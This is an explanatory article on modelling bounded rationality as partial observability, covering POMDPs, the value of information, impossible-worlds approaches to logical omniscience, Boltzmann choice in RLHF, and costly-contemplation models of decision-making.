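# Bounded Rationality Modelled as Partial Observability

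## Two ways to model a chooser who gets it wrong

Bounded rationality is decision-making under limits of time, memory or computing power, so that the chooser may fail to find the best available action. Partial observability means that an agent does not see the full state of the world, only signals that depend on it. Since the 1960s, economists, game theorists and AI researchers have built models that treat bounded rationality as a form of partial observability. In these models, an agent that has all the data but cannot work out what follows from them counts as having failed to observe part of the state of the world, and thinking counts as acquiring information. The usual alternative adds randomness to the choice itself, so that the agent picks better options more often than worse ones but still makes mistakes.

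The study of bounded rationality goes back to Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955). Simon wanted to replace the "economic man" of traditional theory, who can calculate whatever he needs to, with a chooser who has only the information and computing capacity of real organisms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* now applies the term to a wide range of accounts that depart from perfect rationality. Lipman's *Information Processing and Bounded Rationality* (1993) concentrates on models in which the departure comes from limited information processing, which is the sense that matters here.

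Simon had already linked bounded rationality to hidden information in 1955. He wrote that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's skin, and that limits on computation can enter a decision problem as constraints, just as outside facts do. In chess, his example, every position is objectively won, lost or drawn. The player may know only that a position is "won or drawn", because the player has not followed the possible lines far enough (Simon put the number of legal variations over the next sixteen moves of a middle game at about 10^24). The player can see the whole board but has not worked out everything that follows from it.

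Standard economic theory assumes a "rational man" who has an unlimited ability to calculate and makes no mistakes, as Rubinstein (1998) explains in *Modeling Bounded Rationality*. Yet people with the same information differ in how well they can analyse it, and Rubinstein suggests that this accounts for some of the differences in their economic success.

### The box problem

An agent may take $100 in cash or a closed box. The box holds $200 if a certain mathematical statement is true and nothing if it is false. The agent has everything it needs to settle the matter by computation, but it has not done the computation. It gives the $200 a probability of 0.4. In fact the statement is true and the $200 is there. (The puzzle simplifies one from Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, where the contents depend on a distant digit of the square root of 2.)

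Rubinstein's rational man takes the box because he has already done the sum. A hidden-state model explains a poor choice by something the agent has not observed or worked out. In such a model, the agent values the box at 0.4 × $200 + 0.6 × $0 = $80, so it takes the $100 in cash instead. As long as it does no more thinking, it will take the cash every time it gets the same offer, and end up $100 worse off each time.

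The agent chooses correctly, because an agent that maximises expected winnings must take the cash at any probability below one half.

### States, signals and belief states

The standard form for problems with hidden facts is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, define it by six components:

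- a set of states S and a set of actions A;
- a transition function T, which gives the probability of each next state after an action;
- a reward function R;
- a set of possible observations Ω, and an observation function O, which gives the probability of each observation after an action has led to a state.

An observation is a signal: it depends on the state but need not reveal it. The agent therefore keeps a belief state b, a probability distribution over the states given everything it has seen and done so far. After taking action a and observing o, it updates by Bayes's rule:

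b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σ_s T(s, a, s′) b(s) / Pr(o | a, b)

The sum over s is the agent's forecast of which state its action led to. The factor O adjusts that forecast to fit what the agent then observed, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

In a small example from the same paper, an agent is somewhere in a row of four squares. The third square is the goal, which the agent would recognise, and the other three look alike. The agent starts by assigning a probability of one third to each of those three. When it tries to step east, it moves east nine times in ten and west otherwise, but stays put if the end of the row blocks the move. After one step east without seeing the goal, its belief state is 0.100, 0.450, 0 and 0.450. After a second such step, it is 0.100, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern end, even though all the squares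 it has seen look the same.

The belief state is all the memory such an agent needs. Kaelbling and colleagues note that, once the agent has computed it properly, more detail about the past would add no information about the present state.

The box problem is a very small POMDP. It has two states, "full" and "empty", and the belief state assigns them probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6. No action changes the true state. A modeller can add a third action, "compute", which produces an observation without changing the world. The framework allows this without adjustment because it does not distinguish between actions that change the world and actions that gather information.

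### What a signal is worth

Suppose a friend has worked out whether the box is full and reports the answer without error. Before hearing it, the agent expects to take $200 with probability 0.4 and $100 otherwise, an average of $140. If the friend's report is instead wrong one time in five, the agent hears "full" with probability 0.44. It then takes the box, which is worth about $145 on average given that report. Otherwise it takes the cash. Its overall average is $120. If the report is wrong two times in five, the average falls to $100, which the agent could have had by taking the cash without asking.

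The unreliable report is a garbling of the true answer, meaning that someone could produce it from the true answer by adding noise. The statistician David Blackwell called one experiment more informative than another when a decision-maker who runs it can achieve everything the other makes achievable, whatever actions are available. QuantEcon's *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* presents his theorem that signal X serves every Bayesian decision-maker at least as well as signal Y exactly when adding noise can turn X into Y. One direction is easy to see, because if noise can turn X into Y, anyone who has X can add that noise and then do whatever they would have done with Y.

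A related result is that free information never lowers the expected winnings of a single rational agent. Frank Ramsey had a proof in the 1920s, which reached print only as Ramsey (1990), in *Weight or the Value of Knowledge*; L. J. Savage and I. J. Good published versions of their own in 1954 and 1967. The argument, as given by Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, takes one line. Write g(k, j) for the probability of learning result k multiplied by the expected value of action j given k. Then

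Σ_k max_j g(k, j) ≥ max_j Σ_k g(k, j)

On the left, the agent learns k and then picks the best action for it, while on the right it chooses one action before learning k. Waiting cannot be worse on average, because the agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Waiting can still be worse on a particular occasion, since an agent that trusts the unreliable friend will sometimes choose an empty box.

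Skyrms sets out the theorem's conditions. The inquiry must not change the options. Striking a match to check that it is dry breaks this condition, because it uses up the match. The agent must also be certain that it will update correctly and then choose the best action. The theorem fails in Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, which rates an act partly by what the act is evidence for. In *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, Schwarz calls the unrestricted conclusion plainly false. The theorem also covers only a single agent, since in a game other players may react to what someone knows.

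The useful part for bounded rationality is an extension to the case where the agent receives no observation and only thinks. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds as long as the agent regards its future change of mind as learning. Roughly, this means that its current probability for a claim, conditional on its thinking ending at a probability of 0.9 for that claim, must be 0.9. An agent in the box problem that trusts its own arithmetic in this way should expect $140 from doing the computation first, if the computation is free.

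### Types

In a game, the missing facts may be about another player. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, considered two competing firms that do not know each other's costs. Such a game has incomplete information, meaning that the players do not fully know its rules, which include each other's payoffs. This can lead to an infinite regress, because each firm must guess the other's costs, then what the other guesses about its own costs, and so on.

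Harsanyi avoided the regress by adding a lottery before play begins. Nature draws a type for each player from a distribution that everyone knows, and each player sees only their own type. A type is a player's private information; in the example it covers a firm's costs, its finances and how much it knows about its rival. A player who doesn't know the rules of the game can then be modelled as one who hasn't seen the full result of the lottery. Game theorists call this imperfect information, and they already knew how to handle it.

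A player's type can include what they know, so it can also include what they have worked out. For example, a bystander might know that the box is full and see someone take the cash. If the possible types are "has done the computation" and "has not", and both choose well given their beliefs, the bystander can tell at once which type the person is.

### Noise in the choice

A bystander with a noise model would put the same choice down to a slip. In the most common version, Boltzmann-rational choice (also softmax or logit choice), the agent takes action a, of value v(a), with probability

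P(a) = exp(βv(a)) / Σ_c exp(βv(c))

where the sum runs over all the available actions. The rationality parameter β governs how sharply choice favours better actions. In *Impact of Attitude and Bounded Rationality on Collective Behavioral Transitions* (2026), which simulates agents choosing between two alternatives, β = 0 makes each alternative equally likely, and as β goes to infinity the agent always takes the better one.

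With two options, the probability of choosing the better one depends only on the difference in value, and equals 1/(1 + exp(−β × difference)). If values are in dollars, β is measured per dollar. At β = 0.02, the probability is 0.55 when the better option is worth $10 more, 0.88 when the difference is $100 and 0.998 when it is $300.

The formula matters in practice because AI developers train language models on people's comparisons between pairs of outputs, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). To turn these comparisons into a measure of quality, developers must assume something about how people choose. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes Boltzmann choice with a fixed β as the standard assumption. Many systems omit β, which is equivalent to setting it to 1, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning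 from Human Feedback* (2023) explains. The survey also covers a variant in which the person follows the formula 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random. Researchers have justified the formula in several ways, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that inferring people's values accurately will require richer models of bounded rationality.

A Boltzmann chooser who responds to the true values with β = 0.02 per dollar would take the box with probability 1/(1 + e^−2), about 0.88, because the box is worth $200 and the cash $100. This probability does not depend on how hard the statement is to check, so it would still be 0.88 if a computer needed a century to do it.

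That is odd. If the statement is false, the box is worth nothing and the same chooser takes it with probability 0.12. This is even odder, because the chooser's behaviour depends on a fact it has not computed. The table compares the agents over many such boxes, 40% of which are full.

| Agent | Takes a full box | Takes an empty box | Average winnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden-state agent, computation not done | never | never | $100 |
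| Boltzmann chooser, true values, β = 0.02 | 88% of the time | 12% of the time | $128 |
| Agent that has done the computation | always | never | $140 |

An agent could average $128 only if it knew something about what is in the boxes, so the noise model gives the chooser knowledge that it does not have. A modeller can avoid this by putting the agent's own estimates into the formula. If the agent values the box at $80 and the cash is $100, the chance of taking the box is 0.40. But the $80 comes from a belief state, so the result is a hidden-state model with added noise.

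A hidden-state model is useful for working out what the agent must be missing for its choice to have looked best. The error is in the agent's beliefs, so it repeats until they change. A noise model measures how closely choices follow values. Here the error enters after the agent has valued its options, when it chooses among them, and it may not recur on the next try.

A Boltzmann chooser also has at least an even chance of picking the better of two options, as long as β is not negative. People can do worse. In Tversky and Kahneman's Linda problem, people read about a politically active philosophy graduate and judge whether she is more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Most choose the second, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Horter and colleagues use the case to argue that a fixed β treats systematic error as if it were uniform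 noise. They lower β wherever a bias seems likely, so that the suspect answer counts for less in training. But lowering β doesn't describe how most people choose, because even β = 0 predicts an even split. A hidden-state modeller can account for the majority's answer by supposing that they have every fact they need but have not drawn the consequence.

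## Facts not yet worked out as unknown states of the world

L. J. Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the usual foundation for expected utility theory, described a difficulty with his own theory in 1967. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from what the person already knows, so anyone who obeys the axioms must bet as if they had computed it, even when the computation would cost more than the prize. Savage asked whether the theory could drop this requirement or whether doing so would "entail paradox, as I am inclined to believe but am unable to demonstrate" (quoted in Lipman).

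The demand comes from logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical consequence of what it knows. Probability theory imposes this through two rules: every logical truth has probability 1, and if A implies B, B is at least as probable as A. The agent in the box problem breaks the first rule because it gives a true mathematical statement a probability of 0.4.

Philosophers often defend these rules with an argument about betting. An agent who gives the statement a probability of 0.4 should be willing to sell, for 40 cents, a ticket that pays $1 if the statement is true. Since it is true, the agent is bound to lose 60 cents. The philosopher Ian Hacking's reply to Savage the same year, *Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability*, weakens this argument. A bookmaker who also hasn't done the computation doesn't know which side of the bet to take. Hacking proposed that a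 claim is possible for a person as long as they don't know it to be false. A logical truth must then have probability 1 only for someone who knows it is a logical truth, so the agent in the box problem has done nothing wrong.

### Worlds that could not exist

Hacking's proposal is hard to apply when probabilities are attached to states of the world, as they usually are in economics. A state is normally a complete and consistent description of how things might be, and an agent knows a fact if it holds in every state the agent considers possible. If the agent knows the axioms of arithmetic and the rules of inference, they hold in every such state. Because each state is consistent, every theorem also holds in every such state, so the agent knows all the theorems. In the box problem, no state would have an empty box, so the box would be equivalent to a sure $200.

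In *Impossible possible worlds vindicated*, first published in 1975, the logician Hintikka (1989) called the assumption of omniscience "obviously mistaken". He saw that it seemed to count against any use of possible worlds to describe knowledge. He therefore allowed impossible worlds, which are logically inconsistent but which the agent treats as possible because it has not noticed the inconsistency.

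The box problem has one impossible world, in which the box is empty. The POMDP in the previous section already included it as a state labelled "empty", since a POMDP's states don't have to be consistent. When the agent does the computation, it rules out this world, and Bayes's rule moves the probability of 0.6 to "full". Looking inside the box would have had the same effect.

Cozic (2005), in *Impossible states at work*, gives a weather example. Four ordinary states cover the combinations of sunny or not and windy or not, and each has a probability of 1/8. The remaining 1/2 goes to an impossible world in which "it is sunny" is true and "it is sunny or windy" is false. The agent therefore gives 3/4 to "sunny" and only 3/8 to "sunny or windy". When it learns that "sunny" implies "sunny or windy", it drops the impossible world and rescales the rest. The probabilities become 1/2 for "sunny" and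 3/4 for "sunny or windy", so "sunny" is no longer more probable than a statement it implies.

But the probability of sunshine has fallen from 3/4 to 1/2, although the agent has learned only a rule of logic, nothing about the weather. It fell because the modeller put half the probability on a world that was both impossible and sunny. If the modeller had put the extra weight elsewhere, learning the same rule would have changed the forecast differently.

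Logicians have other ways to model agents who are not logically omniscient. A modeller can list the propositions the agent believes, or can keep the ordinary worlds and add a list of the sentences the agent is aware of. Cozic objects to both approaches because the usual decision rules take a set of states as input, and the states in these models are still the ordinary, consistent ones. An agent's weakness at logic therefore doesn't affect its choices unless someone also invents a new decision rule.

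With impossible worlds, the modeller can keep the old decision rule. In Cozic's example, a person buying insurance knows the formulas for their final wealth but has not worked out all the values. If they buy x dollars of cover, they end up with w − px if there is no disaster and y + x if there is. Suppose w = $100,000, y = $20,000 and the price p is 25 cents per dollar, and the person chooses the option with the best worst case. Cover of $64,000 leaves them with $84,000 either way, whereas with no cover they could end up with $20,000, so they should buy it. But a person who hasn't done the sum may think it possible that this much cover would leave them with only $10,000, and will then buy none.

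### Lipman's box

Lipman wanted to bring impossible worlds into Savage's theory. In his version of the puzzle, the agent can take either $100 or a box containing f(1) dollars. The definition of f is on a blackboard: f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Lipman supposes that this digit is not 1, so the box holds $200. The agent can read the definition, and in that sense knows the function, but it does not know the function's value at 1.

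Lipman first objects that the obvious approach, keeping Savage's axioms and adding the impossible states to the list, gives the agent far more to compare. Savage's agent has to rank every act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. With only one possible state, as here, an act is a single number, the amount it pays. If the agent can bet on any of the first 10,000 digits and thinks each digit could be anything, there are at least 100,000 states by Lipman's count, and an act becomes a list of at least 100,000 payments. It is odd for a model of limited reasoning to begin by making the agent rank all such lists.

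Some of the new states would also be bizarre. Suppose that f(x) = 200x and the agent understands multiplication but hasn't noticed that f(1) = 200. The model then needs a state in which 200 times 1 is not 200. If today is dry, a state in which it rains today is also false, but it is at least coherent.

Lipman thinks the most important objection may concern what the agent would prefer after learning something. Savage's axioms require sensible preferences after any event in the state space. Suppose the state space includes a state in which envelope a holds $10 more than b, b holds $10 more than c, and c holds $10 more than a. An agent who learned that this was the state would have no sensible way to choose between the envelopes, but the axioms still require the agent to have well-behaved preferences about them.

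### Deriving the extra states from choices

Lipman solves this by leaving the agent's options unchanged and deriving the impossible worlds from its behaviour. He starts with a set of statements, Φ, and a rule for which collections of statements are consistent. A truly possible state is a consistent collection that would become inconsistent if any other statement were added. He assumes that the set of these states, S, is finite. Acts pay money only in the states of S.

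For each consistent set of information I, the agent has a preference ≿_I, its ranking of the acts after it has received I and done whatever thinking it does. Lipman assumes nothing about how the agent thinks or whether it could predict its own reactions.

Two sets of information, I and I′, are logically equivalent if they are true in the same states of S. An ordinary expected utility maximiser must react to both in the same way, because both rule out the same states. Lipman's agent recognises the equivalence only if it has the same preferences after I as after I′. If its preferences differ, Lipman adds impossible worlds in which one set is true and the other is not, so the agent's preferences determine which worlds are added. For example, an agent that turns down the √2 box must think it possible that f(1) = 0, so its model needs a world in which f(1) = 0.

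The result is an enlarged set of worlds, S*, on which the agent maximises expected utility:

f ≿_I g exactly when E[u(h(f)) | S*(I)] ≥ E[u(h(g)) | S*(I)]

S*(I) contains the worlds, possible or not, in which I is true, and the expectation uses a probability distribution μ over S*. The function u is the agent's utility for money, and h extends each act to the impossible worlds by specifying what it would pay there. In the truly possible worlds, h(f) pays what f pays.

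Lipman then proves when such a representation exists. Leaving aside information that makes the agent indifferent between all acts, its preferences must meet two conditions:

- **Representable:** after each set of information, some utility function ranks the acts as the agent does. This excludes preferences that go round in a circle.
- **Consistent:** say that I tells the agent I′ if it treats I as equivalent to I′, or if adding I′ to I leaves its preferences unchanged. This relation must be transitive, so that if I tells the agent I′ and I′ tells it I″, then I tells it I″. Also, I must tell the agent I′ exactly when it tells the agent each statement in I′.

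Every agent with a representation of this kind meets both conditions. Conversely, if Φ contains at least one contradiction, every agent that meets both conditions has such a representation. Without a contradiction, the two conditions are still enough if the agent's utility for money has no upper or lower limit and no gaps, and if, once the agent recognises that its information leaves only one possible state, it cares only about what an act pays in that state.

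The impossible worlds are part of the modeller's description, like the utility function, so the agent never has to rank acts defined on them, and nobody asks what it would do after learning something contradictory about three envelopes. This also deals with a common complaint about models of limited reasoning, that they make the agent solve a harder problem than the one it could not solve. Requiring this can start a regress of deciding how to decide, which Lipman tried to avoid in a different way in 1991. Here the agent need not calculate expected utilities, because the formula only summarises what it does.

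Lipman's own box example does not fit the formal model well, though. Acts are functions on S, which has only one state here, so a box that in fact holds $200 is the same act as $200 in cash. A person may prefer $200 in cash to $100, and $100 to the box. No single ranking of acts, given one set of information, can express both preferences. Lipman suggests in his conclusion that acts could instead attach payments to statements, so that an agent could respond to the box as described on the blackboard.

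### Framing effects

A framing effect, as Lipman uses the term, occurs when two logically equivalent pieces of information lead to different choices. An agent that has only the definition of f might turn down the box, then accept it when told that f(1) = 200, even though the definition already implies this. Expected utility on the ordinary states rules this out, but expected utility on S* allows it. The model does not cover people who know that two descriptions are equivalent but still react to them differently.

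Lipman suggests contracts as an application. If one party is risk-averse and the other does not mind risk, standard theory predicts a contract that gives the risk-averse party the same amount in every state. But the terms may be complicated, and a risk-averse party who hasn't worked through them may not see that the amount is always the same. They might then prefer a simpler contract that protects them less.

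The Linda problem from the previous section has the same structure. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin (2021), in *Failures of Contingent Thinking*, start from the probabilities that a person gives to statements and build a set of worlds to match. Suppose a person gives 3/4 to Linda being a feminist, 1/4 to her being a bank teller and 1/2 to her being both. Three worlds are enough:

| World | Probability | "Feminist" | "Bank teller" | "Feminist and bank teller" |
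|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | true | false | false |
| B | 1/4 | true | true | true |
| C | 1/4 | false | false | true |

The probabilities add up correctly, and the only mistake is in world C, where Linda is a feminist bank teller but neither a feminist nor a bank teller.

The same answers also fit a person who uses perfect logic but assigns faulty probabilities. Let "feminist" be true in A and B, "bank teller" in B and C, and both only in B, as logic requires. The person then gives probability 1/2 to B but only 1/4 to "B or C". Piermont and Zuazo-Garin prove that, for a large class of behaviour, faulty logic alone can explain exactly what faulty probabilities alone can explain. So a modeller cannot tell from the answers which kind of mistake the person made, but can tell from the bets the person prefers which implication the person missed.

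People can miss an implication without believing in anything impossible. Piermont and Zuazo-Garin discuss an experiment in which each subject voted with two computers on whether a ball was red or blue, and won $2 if the majority was right. Only the computers could see the ball. If it was red, both voted red. If it was blue, each voted blue with a known probability and otherwise red. The subject's vote mattered only when the computers disagreed, which could happen only if the ball was blue, so voting blue was never the worse choice. Yet even after 40 rounds, 80% of subjects voted red more than 15% of the time, which the experimenters counted as failing to vote strategically.

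A modeller can describe such a subject with four ordinary states, in which the ball is red or blue and the subject's vote is decisive or not. A decisive vote on a red ball breaks the rules of this game but is not contradictory. The subject may be reasoning correctly about a game that lacks one of the rules.

### Can impossible worlds explain any choice?

If a modeller may add any world at all, it seems they can explain any choice. They can say that someone who refuses the box has in mind a world where it is empty, and that someone who pays $300 for it has in mind a world where it holds $1,000. These explanations have little value because the modeller could have explained the opposite choice equally well.

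Lipman notes that his representation would be almost trivial if the agent could give all its probability to impossible worlds, so he requires the agent to give some probability to the truly possible states that fit its information. This restriction is weak, since any probability above zero satisfies it.

The consistency condition excludes some ordinary reasoners. Suppose an agent has one hour to compute. In that time it can derive the first 5,000 digits of √2 from the definition, or the 10,000th digit from a printout of the first 5,000, but not both. It therefore cannot get from the definition to the 10,000th digit, which violates transitivity. Lipman says his framework rules out agents with a fixed amount of time or other resources for reasoning. This is a serious gap in a theory of bounded rationality, because a fixed amount of time is one of the most common limits on reasoning.

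These restrictions all concern how the agent's behaviour after one piece of information relates to its behaviour after another. They hardly restrict its behaviour within a single set of information, as Lipman's proof shows. In the version with a contradiction in Φ, he gives every agent the utility function u(x) = x, and so the same attitude to risk, and spreads its probability evenly over all the worlds in S*. He then picks the imaginary payments, h, so that the acts' expected values follow the agent's order of preference. Anything peculiar to an agent's tastes is therefore represented by what it supposes acts would pay in worlds that cannot exist, so it would be a mistake to read the probabilities in such a model as what the agent really believes.

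Lipman can add worlds to model an agent as an expected utility maximiser even if it recognises every logical equivalence but violates Savage's sure-thing principle. This principle holds, roughly, that if two acts have the same outcome in some state, that outcome should not affect the choice between them.

So the worry is largely justified for a single choice, or for many choices made on the same information. Lipman's answer is convincing only when an observer can see how the agent's choices change with its information, and he doubts whether anyone could collect enough of these choices for a conclusive test.

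Philosophers have raised related doubts. *Hintikka and Cresswell on logical omniscience* argues that both of Hintikka's responses to the problem fail. It also finds that Cresswell's rival approach, once repaired, becomes a model in which knowledge is a matter of sentences, which supporters of possible worlds had hoped to avoid. Unrestricted impossible worlds come close to the same result, since the modeller has to stipulate sentence by sentence what is true in each of them.

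A modeller can get firmer predictions by assuming something about how the agent reasons. For example, Lipman considers an agent that always sees when a single statement implies another but may fail to put several statements together. If Φ contains no contradictions, every impossible world for this agent is a mixture of possible ones. For instance, "p or not p" is true in both the possible world "p" and the possible world "not p". Keeping only what these worlds share gives a world in which "p or not p" is true and p is left open, while combining everything in them gives one in which p and not-p are both true. Nicholas Rescher and Robert Brandom built impossible worlds in these two ways in 1979, and Lipman explored the connection in his 1994 paper *Logics for Nonomniscient Agents*.

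Under this assumption, the modeller can no longer use world C, because the agent would see at once that a feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The assumption therefore makes a prediction about the Linda problem that most people's answers contradict.

### Complexity treated as chance

Experience can also limit what an agent may believe about facts it has not worked out. In *Probabilistic representation of complexity*, Al-Najjar, Casadesus-Masanell and Ozdenoren (2003) study agents in a deterministic environment that is too complex for them to describe fully. Such an agent builds a probabilistic model that contains all the patterns it has noticed and allows for important details it has missed. An earlier working paper version, *Subjective Representation of Complexity*, represents the agent's inability to think through every case as uncertainty about random states. Because these random states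 stand in for the missing computation, the model does not need a world in which 200 times 1 is not 200.

The agent is rational in the usual sense, but it makes vague plans instead of detailed ones and likes to keep its options open. In a deterministic environment, someone who had worked everything out would have no reason to do either. The agent in the box problem would pay up to $40 to delay its choice until it learned the answer, because knowing the answer would raise its expected winnings from $100 to $140. The working paper applies the approach to delegation, to preferences that change over time and to games in which two players move at once.

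According to a published summary of *Probabilistic representation of complexity*, the agent's behaviour is consistent with learning from data and shows no systematic errors that others could exploit. This is a much tighter restriction than Lipman's. Each numeral makes up about a tenth of the computed digits of √2. An agent that had learned this would assign a probability of 0.1 to the 10,000th digit being 1. It would value Lipman's box at $180 and take it, unless it was very averse to risk. Lipman's framework allows an agent to turn the box down whatever the known digits are.

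Learning of this kind depends on having many similar cases, which digits provide unusually easily. For a single mathematical conjecture, someone has to decide which other statements are similar enough to count. Logical induction, a later method for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, is one attempt at the general problem. The agent is also safe only from errors that show up as a pattern. If it gives every box a 0.4 chance of being full, and 40% of them are, it is right on average. But a dealer who can do the computation could sell the agent only empty boxes, until the agent noticed that every box on sale was empty.

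## Thinking as a costly and noisy signal about the best action

Lipman's agent either sees an implication or misses it, and the model doesn't include how hard the agent thinks. In other economists' models, the agent decides how much to think, and thinking can improve its estimate without making the agent certain of the answer. These agents see their external situation perfectly but don't know which action is best for them, or which of their options they would enjoy most.

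### Thinking about one's own tastes

Suppose a host will toss a coin to decide where to take a guest for dinner. Heads means a seafood restaurant that serves tuna and salmon, and tails means a steak restaurant that serves filet mignon and ribeye. The guest can name a dish for each restaurant before the toss, or wait for the toss and then name one dish. A guest who already knew their own tastes would be indifferent, but one who finds it tiring to work out what they would like has a reason to wait, because choosing beforehand means thinking about two menus and using only one of the choices. Ergin and Sarver (2010) call this preference for waiting "aversion to contingent planning", and it is the central axiom of their theory in *A Unique Costly Contemplation Representation*.

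The same thing happens in the box problem if checking a statement takes effort worth $30. Suppose a coin toss decides which of two such boxes, each with its own mathematical statement, the agent can take instead of the $100. An agent that sees the coin first will check the relevant statement and can expect $140 − $30 = $110. An agent that must choose before the toss which statements to check can expect $80 if it checks both, $90 if it checks one and $100 if it checks neither. It therefore checks neither, and would pay up to $10 to see the coin first.

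Ergin and Sarver's data are a person's rankings of menus, which are sets of lotteries to choose from later. Suppose the person will choose from menu A with probability α and from menu B otherwise. A plan specifies a choice from each menu, and is itself a lottery. For example, if a fair coin decides the menu, the plan "salmon if heads, filet if tails" gives an even chance of each dish. The set of all plans is therefore a mixture of the two menus, αA + (1−α)B. The axiom is that if A is at least as good as B, it is also at least as good as any mixture of the two.

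Another axiom, independence of degenerate decisions, concerns a person whose choice from a menu counts only with probability α and who otherwise gets a fixed prize. A lower α gives them less reason to think, but swapping the fixed prize for a different one does not change how much thinking is worthwhile. So the swap must not change how they rank two menus mixed with the same prize.

Together with three more standard conditions, these axioms hold exactly when the person ranks menus by

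V(A) = max_G { E[ max_{p∈A} E[U | G] · p ] − c(G) }

U lists the utilities of the possible outcomes, and these utilities depend on a hidden state of the person's tastes. The person picks a signal G about that state, at cost c(G), and then chooses the lottery p that looks best given what they learned. This is the usual formula for acquiring costly information about the outside world, but here an observer sees neither the states nor the signals and has to infer both from the rankings.

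One standard condition is that extra options never make a menu worse. This assumes that reading the menu takes no time or effort and that the person can ignore any option on it. The condition excludes people who prefer a short menu because they fear temptation or regret.

### What menu choices reveal

An observer cannot recover everything in the formula. Ergin and Sarver give an example with three alternatives and three equally likely states of taste. In each state, one person has a single favourite worth 2, and the other two alternatives are worth −1. Another person has a single least favourite worth −2, and the other two are worth 1. The first person can find out whether alternative 1 is the favourite, and the second can find out whether it is the least favourite. For each result, the table gives its probability multiplied by the person's average utility for each alternative after learning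 that result.

| | Alternative 1 looks better than the others | Alternative 1 looks worse than the others |
|---|---|---|
| Person with one favourite | 1/3 × (2, −1, −1) | 2/3 × (−1, 1/2, 1/2) |
| Person with one least favourite | 2/3 × (1, −1/2, −1/2) | 1/3 × (−2, 1, 1) |

The products in each column are equal, so the two people value every menu identically. Nobody can tell from their rankings whether a person has a strong but rare liking or a mild but common one.

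Ergin and Sarver prove that the rankings determine these products and the cost of each way of thinking, apart from the choice of units and zero point. An observer cannot detect from the rankings a way of thinking that is never strictly the best for any menu. The observer can also compare two people's thinking costs. Provided that some sure prize is at least as good as every menu, the first person has lower costs if they choose a menu over a fixed lottery whenever the second does.

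The theory also covers a person with a fixed amount of time to think, a case that Lipman's framework excludes. Someone might have time to consider the seafood or the steak but not both. They would do equally well at either restaurant if they knew in advance which one they were going to, and worse if they had to plan for both. The formula represents this case by giving every available way of thinking the same cost.

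### An unknown best action

Ergin and Sarver's theory describes a single choice. In *Economic Agents as Imperfect Problem Solvers*, Ilut and Valchev (2023) study an agent that repeatedly faces similar problems, such as a household deciding each year how much to spend. The household knows its wealth, its wage and the interest rate. These facts determine its best level of spending, but working it out is a hard mathematical problem. Ilut and Valchev write c*(y) for the policy function, which gives the best action in each situation y. Their agent sees y exactly but does not know c*. In the better-known models of rational inattention, the agent knows the best action in every situation but is unsure which situation it is in.

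When the agent thinks, it receives a signal

η = c*(y) + noise

and combines it with its earlier estimate by Bayes's rule. Suppose the agent's estimate of the best action is 10, with a variance of 4, and thinking produces a signal of 14, whose noise also has a variance of 4. The weight on the signal is 4/(4 + 4) = 1/2, so the agent chooses 12, and its remaining variance is 2. If the best action really is 14, signals will average 14 and actions will average only 12. An observer will see agents under-react to their circumstances, although each of them is making the best use of what it has worked out.

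The agent also chooses how precise the signal should be. It wants to minimise its expected squared error plus a cost that is proportional to the information gained. If its variance is 4 before thinking and v afterwards, the total is

v + κ ln(4/v)

where κ measures how costly thinking is. The total is lowest at v = κ, so the agent thinks until its variance has fallen to κ. If the variance is already that low, it does not think at all. With κ = 2, the agent would choose exactly the signal in the example, at a total cost of about 3.4, compared with 4 if it did no thinking. With κ = 1 it would think harder, and the same signal of 14 would lead it to choose 13. With κ = 4 or more it would stay at 10.

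Ilut and Valchev expect κ to be higher in more complex environments. An agent facing a century of computation would therefore have a very high κ and would act on its initial estimate, unlike the Boltzmann chooser in the box problem.

### Habits and novelty

An insight about one situation is often useful in similar ones. Ilut and Valchev model this with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any set of points are jointly normal. The closer two situations are, the more correlated the agent expects their best actions to be.

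If the agent with κ = 2 that has just chosen 12 meets the same situation again, it repeats 12 without thinking, because its variance there is already 2. It may instead meet a different situation where it also initially expected the best action to be 10, with a correlation of 0.5 between the two. What it learned earlier raises this estimate from 10 to 11 and lowers the variance from 4 to 3.5. Since 3.5 is more than κ, the agent thinks again and gives the new signal a weight of about 0.43, compared with 0.5 in a completely unfamiliar situation.

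So the agent thinks harder when its situation is unusual and otherwise acts on memory. Ilut and Valchev cite field studies that fit this pattern. For example, people who move house reconsider how they travel, and loan officers who receive surprising information about borrowers seem to rethink how they evaluate borrowers, and then make better decisions. These studies support the link between novelty and rethinking, but not the particular formula for it.

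An agent decides whether to think based on the error it expects rather than its actual error, so it has no reason to reconsider when it is confidently wrong.

### Learning traps

A wrong belief can last especially long if it keeps the agent in familiar situations. Ilut and Valchev call this a learning trap. It occurs only if the agent's variance is below κ around some situation and its current policy brings it back there after small shocks.

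In their model of saving, households can get stuck in poor spending habits in two ways. A household that overestimates how much it should spend runs down its wealth until it reaches its borrowing limit. It then stays there, in familiar circumstances, and never rethinks its spending. Other households settle at a comfortable level of wealth because they spend heavily when they have more than usual and cut back sharply when they have less. They can easily afford to smooth their spending, but their habit keeps their wealth stable, so nothing prompts them to change the habit.

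In a simulated economy, 71% of households are in a learning trap at any time. Each period, a trapped household has a 0.8% chance of leaving, and a household outside the trap has a 6.9% chance of entering. The table compares the results with data and with a version of the economy in which every household knows its best policy.

| | Data | Costly thinking | Best policy known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Households with almost no savings | 23% | 22% | 0.7% |
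| Average spending out of an extra dollar | 20–60 cents | 30 cents | 5 cents |
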